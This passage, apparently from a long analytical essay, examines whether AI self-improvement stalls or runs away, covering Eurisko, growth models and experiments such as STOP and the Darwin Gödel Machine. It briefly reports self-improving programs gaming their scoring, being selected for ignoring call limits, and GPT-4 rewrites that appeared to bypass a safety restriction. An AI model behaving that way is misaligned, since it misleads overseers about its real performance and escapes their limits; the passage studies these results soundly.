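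Eurisko may have stopped improving partly because Lenat decided to move on. In 1983 he wrote that he and his colleagues had "just now achieved some successes" in discovering heuristics, and the next year he began Cyc. He never claimed to have run Eurisko for years without result. His judgment that it had stalled deserves some weight, because he knew the program best and had little reason to play down his own success. But he was judging whether more work would be worthwhile, and another researcher might have kept going.

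### Rebuilding and rerunning the programs

Outsiders had little information about Eurisko for forty years. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a forum post, asked whether the program might have been another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious signals. After half an hour with Lenat's most detailed papers, the post's author still couldn't tell what Eurisko's main loop looked like. The post also claimed that nobody had seriously tried to confirm the results, as far as its author knew, but Haase had built a prototype almost directly from Lenat's descriptions more than twenty years earlier. His 1987 paper doesn't report that the prototype matched Eurisko's discoveries. Paraprogramming Dispatches' *Some documents on AM and EURISKO* mentions Pythagoras, a simple imitation of AM in a textbook by Steven Tanimoto.

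Lenat said in later life that he had kept no copy of AM or Eurisko. He died in August 2023, and that November a programmer searched the web for the AM file names given in his thesis and found the files, along with Eurisko, in an archive of old files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Earlier searches had missed them because Lenat's files in the archive were password-protected while he was alive.

AM's files may come from different versions of the program. white-flame notes that one of the main files is much newer than the rest and that Lenat had split another in two, so a working copy might need older versions. Eurisko is in better condition. The instructions for running Lenat's recovered program explain how to compile and start it in Medley, the modern version of Interlisp, and *What people are saying*, a Medley project page, mentions a video of Eurisko running.

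These accounts confirm that Eurisko exists and runs, but they don't report that it has repeated any of Lenat's results. Nobody has yet announced a new count of useful heuristics, a second H59 or a tournament-winning fleet from the recovered code.

A new run of Eurisko might not reproduce the results Lenat reported, even if his reports were accurate. He did much of the later work at Xerox, where his computer saved the whole contents of its memory, including whatever the program had learned. A programmer who joined him on Cyc remembered that Lenat had been working continuously in one memory image for three years, and thought the image had almost certainly disappeared. The Stanford files may therefore contain an earlier version of Eurisko, without many of the heuristics it later wrote.

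## Arguments about what the two cases prove

Nobody has established why Eurisko stopped, but people have drawn general conclusions from it. Some think a program needs general cognition before it can keep improving itself, while others think self-improvement always eventually stops, no matter how capable the improver is.

### The threshold argument

Yudkowsky leans toward the first view. In 2008 he pointed out that people had designed both compilers and Eurisko, and that the programs were so much worse than humans at improving designs that they could improve themselves only slightly. His 2013 report suggests that such programs may be like mice, which would struggle to do better than chance at modifying mice. In that case, an AI would contribute very little to its own design until human computer scientists had made it about as good at computer science as they are.

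He offers this only as one possibility, because the history of life suggests that the threshold could be lower. Natural selection has no foresight and can't write computer science papers, yet it produced human intelligence by mutating, recombining and selecting organisms. By a naive estimate, this enormous search went through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms before humans appeared, whereas Eurisko's search covered about 10,000 battles. Human engineers understand much more than natural selection does, so they need far fewer attempts.

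A program somewhere between natural selection and human engineers might still start an intelligence explosion. Its improvements might be less clever than a computer scientist's, but it could find many more of them and use each one in its next search. Natural selection never had that last advantage, since it didn't use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to choose the next mutations.

The top of Yudkowsky's range for the threshold is a fast, parallel version of John von Neumann that explores computer science more deeply and widely than all previous AI designers. If that AI couldn't build anything better than itself, people couldn't either. His median guess is well above an improved optimizing compiler and well below this von Neumann. He bases it mostly on ignorance, because the range is so wide that the threshold probably isn't close to either end.

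New programs regularly combine more intelligence with more searching than any earlier program, and none has set off an explosion. Yudkowsky infers that the next one has much less than a 50% chance of doing so, but that the chance of an explosion at some point over several decades is much higher. For example, if each such program had an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one of 35 programs would set off an explosion would be about 50%.

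The two cases are consistent with a threshold for runaway self-improvement, but they don't show what a program needs to cross it. Eurisko lacked general cognition, but it also lacked knowledge of most fields and a reliable way to score its own rules. Natural selection is a counterexample to the broadest version of the view that improvement requires general cognition, since it improved organisms for billions of years without any cognition. General cognition may still be necessary for *self*-improvement, or for improvement in fewer than 10³⁰ attempts.

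### Flatline or runaway

*[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes a bolder claim that Yudkowsky made in 2008. He argued that if a process that is good at developing other processes is turned on itself, it should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for runaway self-improvement. He considered the likelihood of anything resembling human-scale progress "unbelievably low".

The multiplier k shows why this is plausible. After 50 rounds, the gain per round shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size if k is 0.9, and grows to about 117 times its original size if k is 1.1. For the gain to end up between half and double its original size, k has to be between about 0.986 and 1.014.

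However, this calculation assumes that k stays the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of self-improving AI, discusses a common model in which the rate of progress depends on a power of current capability. If A is capability and c is a constant, then:

rate of change of A = c × Aᵖ

The outcome depends on the exponent p:

| p | Growth of capability |
|---|---|
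| below 0 | slower and slower, but never quite stops |
| 0 | the same amount in every period |
| 1/2 | with the square of time |
| 1 | exponential |
| above 1 | reaches infinity in a finite time |

Any p from 0 up to 1 gives progress that neither stops nor runs away. Suppose p is 1/2, c is 1 and capability starts at 1. Capability is then 36 after 10 periods and 2,601 after 100. The first doubling takes about 0.8 of a period, but doubling from the level at period 100 takes about 42 periods. Someone who looked only at percentage growth might think progress had stalled, although capability never stops rising.

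Only exponential growth needs an exact value of p, which is why economists call it a "knife-edge" solution. But as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, that narrowness comes partly from the choice of equation. If the rate of progress is A × log(A), for instance, capability grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. This could happen if A counted AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number because they learned a little from each other. Similarly, how narrow the gap between flatline and runaway looks depends on which growth curves someone considered likely beforehand.

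The paper also shows that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time per generation shrinks toward zero. If each new AI took three months to train, capability could still grow by ever larger steps, but only four times a year. That might be a runaway by Yudkowsky's standards but slow enough for people to watch it happen.

Steady, moderate self-improvement would therefore be strong evidence against the flatline-or-runaway claim. The clearest case would be a program that improved itself by 5% a year for ten years, using the same hardware and no new ideas from people. Ten years of steady gains in rustc wouldn't count, because people supply most of its improvements. A few rounds of moderate improvement wouldn't be enough either, because k has to pass through 1 if it rises from 0.5 to 2.

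### The bootstrap fallacy

The idea that self-improvement always runs out has a longer history. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that many researchers in AI and cognitive science thought it was a mistake, a "bootstrap fallacy", to believe that a machine could improve itself without limit. They based this view on half a century of experience. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, listed self-improvement as one of seven topics. John McCarthy's Advice Taker program, proposed in 1958, never showed the general learning ability he wanted. Later programs either learned from experience within a fixed area or were general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

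Hall notes with some irony that AM and Eurisko became the usual examples of the fallacy because they came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted. Genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, reached the same limit on complexity. Animals also seem to support the pessimists. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build even a chimp-level AI, and individual humans' learning also levels off as they grow up.

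A more theoretical argument concerns inductive bias, the assumptions that a learner uses to go beyond its data. A program that sees the numbers 2, 4 and 6 can predict 8 immediately if it assumes that they lie on a straight line, but it can't predict anything if it treats every continuation as equally likely. However, a program that always assumes straight lines will never learn a curve. Stronger assumptions speed up learning but limit what can be learned, so the pessimists conclude that a fully general learner would be too slow to be usable.

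Hall thinks the scientific community provides the best reply. Individual scientists often have the wrong bias and get stuck, but others have different biases, as when Alfred Wegener argued for continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. A community can search through many biases until it finds one that suits the problem, and Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn in the long run. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them. On this view, the earlier failures all involve brains and programs below the necessary level, so even a hundred such failures wouldn't show what happens above it.

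He makes a similar argument about evolution. Like AM, evolution searches for structures, and each new structure enlarges the space it has to search. If that growth were enough to stop a search, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, something must have kept the search manageable as organisms became more complex.

Science is a better counterexample to exhaustion than evolution is, because scientists use their discoveries to make further discoveries. But science isn't a closed loop, since the number of scientists and the money they spend have also grown. Data on research productivity are needed to separate the effect of this growth from the effect of earlier discoveries. Scientists also can't redesign their own brains. A few centuries without a visible upper bound is weak evidence that there is none.

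Hall's own conclusion is closer to the threshold argument than to the bootstrap fallacy. He expects unlimited self-improvement to require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so he thinks any takeoff would be slower than others had imagined. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. That reason for expecting a slow takeoff has weakened, since AI systems now help write the code for new ones.

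### Logarithmic returns

Self-improvement would also run out if each further improvement took exponentially more work to find. This is the argument for an "intelligence fizzle", which Yudkowsky sets out but doesn't accept. In natural logarithms (ln), 1,000 units of work give these returns before and after reinvestment:

ln(1,000) = 6.908

ln(1,000 + 6.908) = 6.915

Reinvesting 6.908 units raises the return by only 0.007, so k is about 0.001.

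Yudkowsky writes that such a series converges very quickly. That is true if the program adds only its latest return to the original 1,000 each time, because the returns then stay at 6.915. If it adds all its returns so far, the third return is 6.921 and the returns keep rising forever, but extremely slowly. The return doesn't double until the total investment reaches a million, after about 78,000 rounds.

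In that case, the program's total investment still doubles after 137 rounds, so the program isn't strictly on a plateau. But a program that collected 6.908 units every round, without any feedback, would take 145 rounds, so nearly all the growth comes from continuing to work rather than from self-improvement.

The argument depends on whether returns are logarithmic, which can depend on the units. Chess Elo ratings, for example, use a logarithmic scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten times as many points as the opponent. If each tenfold increase in computing power added 200 rating points, a program's rating would grow with the logarithm of its computing power, but the ratio of its score to a fixed opponent's would grow with the square root of that power. For self-improvement, the relevant measure is how much a gain helps the program find the next one. Lenat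 measured that for Eurisko only in one rerun on a job it had already done.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a proof by Matt Mahoney that also produces a logarithm. Like the result that Yudkowsky dismissed, it concerns Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a program's shortest description. If a program improves itself without outside input, its first version and a version number are enough to determine any later version. The number one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, so the millionth version can be only slightly more complex than the first. But Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure speed, so the proof doesn't rule out improvements that make a program faster. A short program that works through every possible game could eventually play perfect checkers, while an equally short one with a better method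 might do so in a second.

### Attempts to prove a general limit

Chalmers based his case for an intelligence explosion on the claim that people will probably create AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. His case did not rely on any existing program. In *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, McDermott (2012) objected that no such method exists if P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP is the widely believed but unproven conjecture that for some problems, checking an answer is fast but no method of finding one is fast in every case.

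McDermott's version of an extendible method has to produce programs that quickly solve every problem in one of these hard classes, up to larger and larger sizes. In a survey of the debate, Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that P ≠ NP is probably true, but replied that an intelligence explosion doesn't require a method that powerful. They argued that a program only has to improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, who can't solve all those problems quickly either. Muehlhauser later reported that McDermott had accepted this reply. Compilers also make useful inlining decisions without finding the best combination.

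The reply doesn't answer McDermott's other complaint, that Chalmers hadn't shown existing methods to be extendible *enough*. A method can be extended once or twice without coming close to human intelligence. Lenat, for example, extended AM's method to make Eurisko, which did more than AM but also stopped making progress.

Yampolskiy makes the broader claim that systems with positive feedback always end up in an attractor, a region of possible states that they can't leave. His example is a compiler that optimizes itself, gaining perhaps 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. These figures are illustrative. An ordinary compiler gains nothing the second time, but the figures nearly match Yudkowsky's example of a compiler that runs out of time, whose speed rises from 1 to 1.20 and then to 1.24, a further gain of 3.3%.

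The claim that positive feedback always settles at an attractor is either false or too weak to matter. Compound interest is positive feedback, and mathematically it grows without limit. Real systems eventually reach limits because matter and energy are finite. But an AI that levelled off at a million times its designers' ability would also have reached an attractor, and it would have confirmed Good's prediction. The pessimists need to show that the attractor is *low*, and we can infer little from a compiler's attractor about where another system's would be.

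Yampolskiy doesn't count the compiler as recursive self-improvement. He reserves that term for systems that improve their own ability to improve, and theorizes that they would escape diminishing returns. He knew of no working example in 2015. Under this definition, a program that stalls was never recursively self-improving, so no stalled program could show that recursive self-improvement eventually stalls.

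Some of his other arguments would apply even to a program with general cognition. One is the "Munchausen obstacle", named after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A squirrel can't understand how its own brain works, and a smarter mind has a more complicated brain to understand. As a system improves, the difficulty of understanding its own workings might grow faster than its intelligence. This is a real possibility, but engineers often improve one part of a machine without understanding the rest, and brains improved through natural selection, which involves no understanding.

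He also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program can't solve a problem but can rewrite itself into one that does, then the rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, so it could solve it all along. This argument uses "can" both for what a program can do now and for what it could do after changing itself. A child who can't do calculus today may learn it in ten years. If the child's present abilities include everything it could ever learn, the proof is correct, but it doesn't limit how much the child will learn.

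### Observations that would separate the explanations

Two explanations predict that a self-optimizing compiler and Eurisko would stall. One is that sustained self-improvement requires general cognition, which they lacked. The other is that self-improvement always exhausts itself. Suppose Eurisko had a 99% chance of stalling under the first explanation and a 100% chance under the second. Its stalling should then have shifted the odds between them by about 1%, toward the second.

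Eurisko's failure is stronger evidence against the idea that a few hundred good heuristics are enough to start an explosion. If Eurisko had only a 20% chance of stalling under that idea, and would almost certainly have stalled otherwise, its failure should have raised the odds against the idea about fivefold. The compiler provides even less evidence than Eurisko, because an ordinary self-optimizing compiler provably stops improving, whichever view of minds is correct.

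Yudkowsky proposes that each side write down the growth curves it considers possible and say which observations would rule them out. He thinks that history already rules out most regular curves that wouldn't lead to an explosion. Applied to the two explanations here, his proposal might produce predictions like these:

| Observation | If general cognition was the missing ingredient | If self-improvement always exhausts itself |
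|---|---|---|
| A narrow program improves itself | it stalls | it stalls |
| A more capable improver takes over the same loop | larger gains that last longer | perhaps larger gains at first, but they still fade |
| A generally capable improver runs for many rounds | gains continue | gains shrink toward nothing |

The second observation is the easiest to make, but on its own it shows only that ability affects the gains. If a better improver raises the plateau from 10% to 30%, it might still have run out of improvements, only later. If the plateau doesn't move, the task may have a low ceiling. In Traveller, for instance, even a brilliant designer can't do better than the best fleet the rules allow.

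The third observation is closer to a direct test. Gains would have to continue over many rounds while computing power and human help stayed the same, because an increase in either could hide a decline in the program's own contribution. Researchers would also have to measure the gains on new tasks, so that a program couldn't score well by raising its own marks, as H59 did.

The source of the improver's ability also matters. If researchers replace the model in a loop with a stronger one trained separately, they can learn whether greater ability produces improvements, but not whether those improvements would increase the program's ability. For k to exceed 1, the changes a program makes have to leave it better at finding the next ones.

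## Experiments: programs that use language models to improve themselves

Language models can write code for almost any field, so a program built around one has some of the generality that compilers and Eurisko lacked. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well such programs can improve their own code. Several improved a great deal, but people had trained the models, written the tests and designed much of the search for improvements.

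### The common design

A language model takes in text and produces text. To get better results, programmers often wrap it in a scaffold, an ordinary program that calls the model several times and processes its answers. A scaffold might prompt the model for ten ways to fix a bug, test each one and keep the best. The scaffold is itself code, so the model can rewrite it.

In each round, the scaffold sends its own source code to the model with a prompt to improve it. A test scores the new version, usually on programming problems, and a version that scores well becomes the starting point for the next round. The numbers the model learned in training normally don't change. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) lists several recent systems that work this way.

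Eurisko changed its heuristics, which held much of its knowledge, but never managed to improve the control loops that used them, whereas the new programs rewrite their control code and leave the language model, which holds their knowledge, unchanged. Eurisko scored its own rules, and Lenat removed bad ones each morning. In the new programs, an automatic test does most of the judging. The model also starts with the broad knowledge that Lenat hoped to supply through Cyc.

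### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built a scaffold that they call an improver. It takes a program and a way of scoring it, asks the model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is a program too, so they applied it to itself:

I₁ = I₀(I₀)

I₂ = I₁(I₁)

I₃ = I₂(I₂)

Each round starts from the latest improver, so the proof that a self-compiling compiler stops changing doesn't apply.

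To score an improver, the system uses it to improve other programs and averages their scores. This takes many calls to the model for every candidate. Testing new rules was slow in Eurisko for a similar reason.

The main task was learning parity with noise. Suppose a hidden rule gives 1 if an odd number of the second, fifth and seventh bits of a ten-bit string are 1. A program gets example strings with their labels, some of which are wrong, and has to predict the labels of new strings. Random guessing is right about 50% of the time. With ten bits there are only 1,024 possible rules, so a good program can find the right one.

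With OpenAI's GPT-4, the first improver scored 61%. The score on new examples, averaged over five runs, rose during the first three rounds, though it sometimes fell in individual runs. The researchers also wrote a simple improver that kept prompting the model for better versions until it reached its limit on model calls, and it scored 64.2%. Up to about three points of any gain over 61% could therefore have come from making more of the allowed model calls.

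Scores fell with the weaker models. With GPT-3.5, the average dropped over 25 runs, and only 12% of the runs improved by at least 3%. Scores with Mixtral, an open model, declined more slowly, partly because many of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation. GPT-3.5 had started at 65%, higher than GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 writing more ambitious programs that ran out of time, such as one that trained a neural network. A model's first score was therefore a poor guide to how well it could improve the improver.

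The models do differ, but the design of the loop exaggerates the difference. The system keeps only its latest improver, so one bad rewrite can damage all the later ones. If it had gone back to the best earlier version whenever a rewrite failed, the weaker models' results would probably have levelled off instead of declining.

Zelikman and colleagues also tested one of the better GPT-4 improvers, produced by four rounds on the parity task, on five other tasks without further changes. It beat the original improver on all five. On 3-SAT, where the goal is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of short conditions, the score rose from 21% to 75%. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. Because they chose a good improver for this test, the results show what a successful run can achieve rather than the average.

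Most of the ideas GPT-4 proposed were established search methods. Beam search, for example, keeps several of the best attempts and develops each further. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse version early on to get past a point where no small change helps. GPT-4 had learned these methods in training, but some of the ways it used them in scaffolds resembled systems that researchers published only after its training data ended. A frozen model has far more such methods to draw on than an optimizing compiler does, but later rounds don't add to what it learned in training.

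Some high scores were false. One improver's solution had an "accuracy" of over 1,000% because it returned the predictions in an unexpected shape. If a program compares a column of 30 predictions with a row of 30 answers, for example, it can make 900 comparisons. About 450 will match by chance, and dividing 450 by 30 gives 1,500%. As with Eurisko's H59, the score rose because of a flaw in the scoring.

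A higher score could also reflect extra computing rather than a better improver. When the researchers didn't strictly enforce the limits on model calls, improvers that ignored them scored better, so the loop selected those improvers. In a separate test of 10,000 rewrites, GPT-4, which was better at improving the program, produced code that appeared to bypass a safety restriction 0.42% of the time, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5.

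### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system also kept an archive of earlier versions, so the search could return to any of them.

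Their program is a coding agent, a scaffold that lets a model read, write and run code. At first it had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive. OpenAI's o1 model reads a record of a task that agent failed and proposes one new feature. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes that feature into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive.

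The system favors agents that score well and have few working descendants. Each agent's weight in the draw is:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no working children and 0.05 if it has nine. An agent that solves 20% and has no working children has a weight of about 0.047, so it is almost as likely to be selected as the stronger agent with nine.

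Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems in open-source Python software, and Polyglot consists of shorter exercises in six programming languages. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 38% on a sample of Polyglot. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The best independently checked open-source agent that people had built around the same model scored 51% on the same SWE-bench tasks.

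Some changes let the agent view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. Others made it try again if its answer was empty or changed only the tests, or let it make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best.

Progress wasn't steady. At rounds 4 and 56, an ancestor of the final SWE-bench agent scored lower than the version it came from, but the search later built a better agent from it. The best score therefore rose at least once in the 24 rounds after round 56. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

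### Runs without self-modification or an archive

Three comparison runs each changed one part of the system. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, even to agents that had become much better than it. In the second, the system had no archive and always continued from the latest working version. The third kept the archive but always continued from the best agent so far.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
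|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always continues from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

When the original agent made every change, the SWE-bench score rose early and then flattened. It still gained 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the improvement didn't require an agent that was better at making changes. The other 11 points are some of the best evidence so far that an improved program can be better at improving itself.

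The share of new agents that could still edit code also supports this. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the original agent made all the modifications. Over 80 rounds, that amounts to 41 working agents instead of 26. But o1 proposed the features throughout both runs, so the better agents had mainly become better at carrying out suggestions.

The archive made a bigger difference than self-modification. Without it, self-modifying agents gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot, because one bad change held back everything that followed. People designed the archive and the rule for choosing from it, and the agents couldn't alter either.

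The compared runs also differed in cost, although they had the same number of rounds. On SWE-bench, each run without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000, compared with $22,000 for the full system. With the larger budget, the original agent could have made changes for more than twice as many rounds. Its performance had already leveled off, so the extra rounds might not have helped much, but a comparison at equal cost would have shown whether they did.

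Chance could also account for part of the difference. On the 50 Polyglot tasks, the full system solved 19 and the version without self-modification solved 14. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result was fairly repeatable. Zhang and colleagues don't give a standard deviation for the comparison runs.

### Overfitting and extra attempts

A program that goes through 80 versions and keeps the highest scorer will tend to pick one that was lucky on the test, a form of overfitting to the questions used for selection. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the sample of 50 tasks but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. About 7 of the 24 points gained on the sample therefore disappeared on the full benchmark.

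Another weakness of SWE-bench was that o1's instructions for finding improvements included the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task. The model could in principle have proposed a feature that worked only on those tests, but Zhang and colleagues read through the changes and found no sign of this.

Results on a different benchmark are more reassuring, because the agents had learned something useful beyond their own tests. The agent that had developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that had developed on Polyglot. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the Polyglot agent raising the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

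Part of the gain also came from using more computing per task. Better agents generally cost more to run, though not always. Suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks in one attempt, its attempts are independent, and it always recognizes a correct answer. With three attempts it would solve 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, without getting any better at a single attempt. Real agents gain much less from retrying, because they often fail again on a task they have failed once. A fair comparison would give the old agent as much computing per task as the new one.

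The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) includes comparison with the earlier agent "under comparable conditions" in its definition of self-improvement. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) follows stricter rules than most experiments. Each run lasts 15 rounds, and each set of instructions gets ten runs. A separate program scores every saved version on fresh data only after the run has ended, and scripts check the starting files for leaked answers. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* tests whether an agent can choose which changes to keep by inspecting the code, without seeing task scores. The agent then could not overfit to the benchmark during the search. This would also avoid one of the largest costs, since Zhang and colleagues spent about $350 to test one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks.

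### Newer systems and their plateaus

Several successors try to choose better starting points for the next round. An agent that scores well isn't necessarily good at producing better agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, therefore rates an agent by its clade, the agent together with its descendants. This rating is closer to the multiplier k than a test score is, because it reflects the improvements an agent leads to.

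Most earlier systems planned each change from one failed attempt. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can compare an agent's attempts at several tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. Liu and colleagues prove that these comparisons speed up improvement if every change adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever other changes the agent has made. That assumption leaves out the feedback that runaway improvement depends on, because no change can make later changes more valuable. If the set of possible changes is limited, the faster search would only reach the best combination sooner.

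Other systems can edit the procedure that produces the changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two of them, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, made gains in several fields. Making the procedure editable removes one of the fixed parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but a frozen model still writes the new procedure.

*Organon* (2026) gives the most detail about plateaus. Its agent searches for better solutions to problems in mathematics, programming contests and computing, and it can change how it organizes the search. It made its first change after a median of four attempts, and it made a median of 11 changes per run. In seven runs, the agent made no progress until it changed its procedure. But it never made more than eight attempts before changing the original procedure, which therefore had few chances to succeed.

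Later in the runs, the agent got past several long plateaus:

- On a geometry problem, the best result stood for 35 attempts, until the agent began setting the computing time for each attempt according to how much its predecessor had used.
- On another mathematical problem, nothing improved for 41 attempts, until the agent showed its workers the code of the strongest rival solutions.
- In a programming contest, a 20-attempt plateau ended after the agent stopped building so often on a leading solution that had run out of improvements, and combined solutions instead.

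Someone who stopped the second run after 40 attempts would have mistaken a pause in improvement for the end of it. The changes are the kind of workaround that Yudkowsky expected of an intelligent agent, but they don't show that the agent can keep escaping plateaus. A run that kept the old procedure might also have improved eventually, and the problems may each have a best solution that no procedure can beat.

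The gains from language-model loops therefore continue for more than a round or two, and sometimes resume after a long pause. None of these results shows improvements growing from round to round in a way that would put k above 1. Benchmark percentages don't measure such growth very well, because going from 40% to 50% probably requires solving harder tasks than going from 20% to 30%.

### Stronger models in the same scaffold

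Zhang and colleagues also tried different models in both the starting and final agents. This shows how much each model gained from the same finished scaffold, though they didn't repeat the 80 rounds with each model.

| Benchmark and model | Starting agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
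| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the newer Claude model gained 40.5 points and o3-mini gained 10. With the crude original tools, the three models had scored about the same. On Polyglot, the Claude models hardly gained anything from a scaffold that had more than doubled o3-mini's score. Zhang and colleagues take both sets of results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but the Polyglot results suggest that many of the changes made up for weaknesses in o3-mini.

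The starting Polyglot agent also scored higher with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (32.0%) than the final agent did with o3-mini (30.7%), so changing the model raised the score slightly more than 80 rounds of self-improvement did.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a much larger difference between models. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, and the result has to pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

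This isn't a self-improvement loop, because the models worked on a separate program and their changes to it didn't make the next Claude better. It does resemble the experiment in which a more capable improver takes over the same task. Opus 4's threefold gain can't have been the limit of the task, since a later model went much further with the same goal and checks.

Anthropic, which makes the models, reported these figures itself and warns that the multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The 52-fold speed-up doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. Anthropic also doesn't report how much computing each model used or how the speed-up grew during a session. Without that information, we can't tell how much of the difference came from better ideas and how much from longer work, or whether Mythos Preview had itself reached a plateau.

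Another Anthropic experiment shows how a large gain on a fixed test can shrink elsewhere. Claude agents worked on how a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

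The model's ability therefore seems to matter a lot in both the Self-Taught Optimizer and these later tests. But people at AI companies improved that ability by training new models.

### Feeding improvements back into the model

A model can learn from its own output. Zelikman and colleagues describe an earlier method, STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems and then trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers. A related method treats the most common answer among many attempts as the correct one.

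Suppose a model solves a problem in 3 out of 10 attempts and gives the same wrong answer in the other 7. Training on the attempts that match the known correct answer should make success more likely, but training on those that match the majority answer reinforces the mistake. If the model never solves the problem, neither method gives it anything useful to learn from. The model can still improve if learning the problems it sometimes solves enables it to solve harder ones. Once that stops happening, further progress requires new problems, better feedback or a different method.

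A system could also change its model by rewriting the training process. Zhang and colleagues imagine a later version of their system that could do this, but they left the ability out because training a large model is so expensive. AlphaEvolve, the Google system whose method also found new compiler heuristics, has made a small change of this kind.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AlphaEvolve system found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, a basic operation in Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so it had improved the process that produces them.

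Making the operation 23% faster reduces the time it takes by about 19%. If that cut total training time by 1%, the operation had taken up only about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%. To save more, AlphaEvolve would have to speed up other parts of the process, and the possible savings from each are also limited. It has found gains elsewhere, including a speed-up of as much as 32.5% in a calculation that many language models use and a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

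A 1% saving also makes training cheaper but does not by itself make the model smarter. If Google used the saving to train Gemini 1% longer, the model might become very slightly better at proposing changes to programs. Google DeepMind reports no measurement of that effect, and estimating k would require one. The time people save may matter more, since optimizing an operation of this kind took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

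People also help decide what counts as a good result. The user normally supplies the program that scores AlphaEvolve's results, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) says that Google now uses the system regularly in designing its next AI chips. In two days, the system also found better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. These improvements could make later Gemini models cheaper to train and run. But the 2026 account gives no second figure for Gemini's training time, so we cannot tell whether the model that trained 1% faster helped find the next saving any sooner.

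## Historical record: research in which people and tools improve each other

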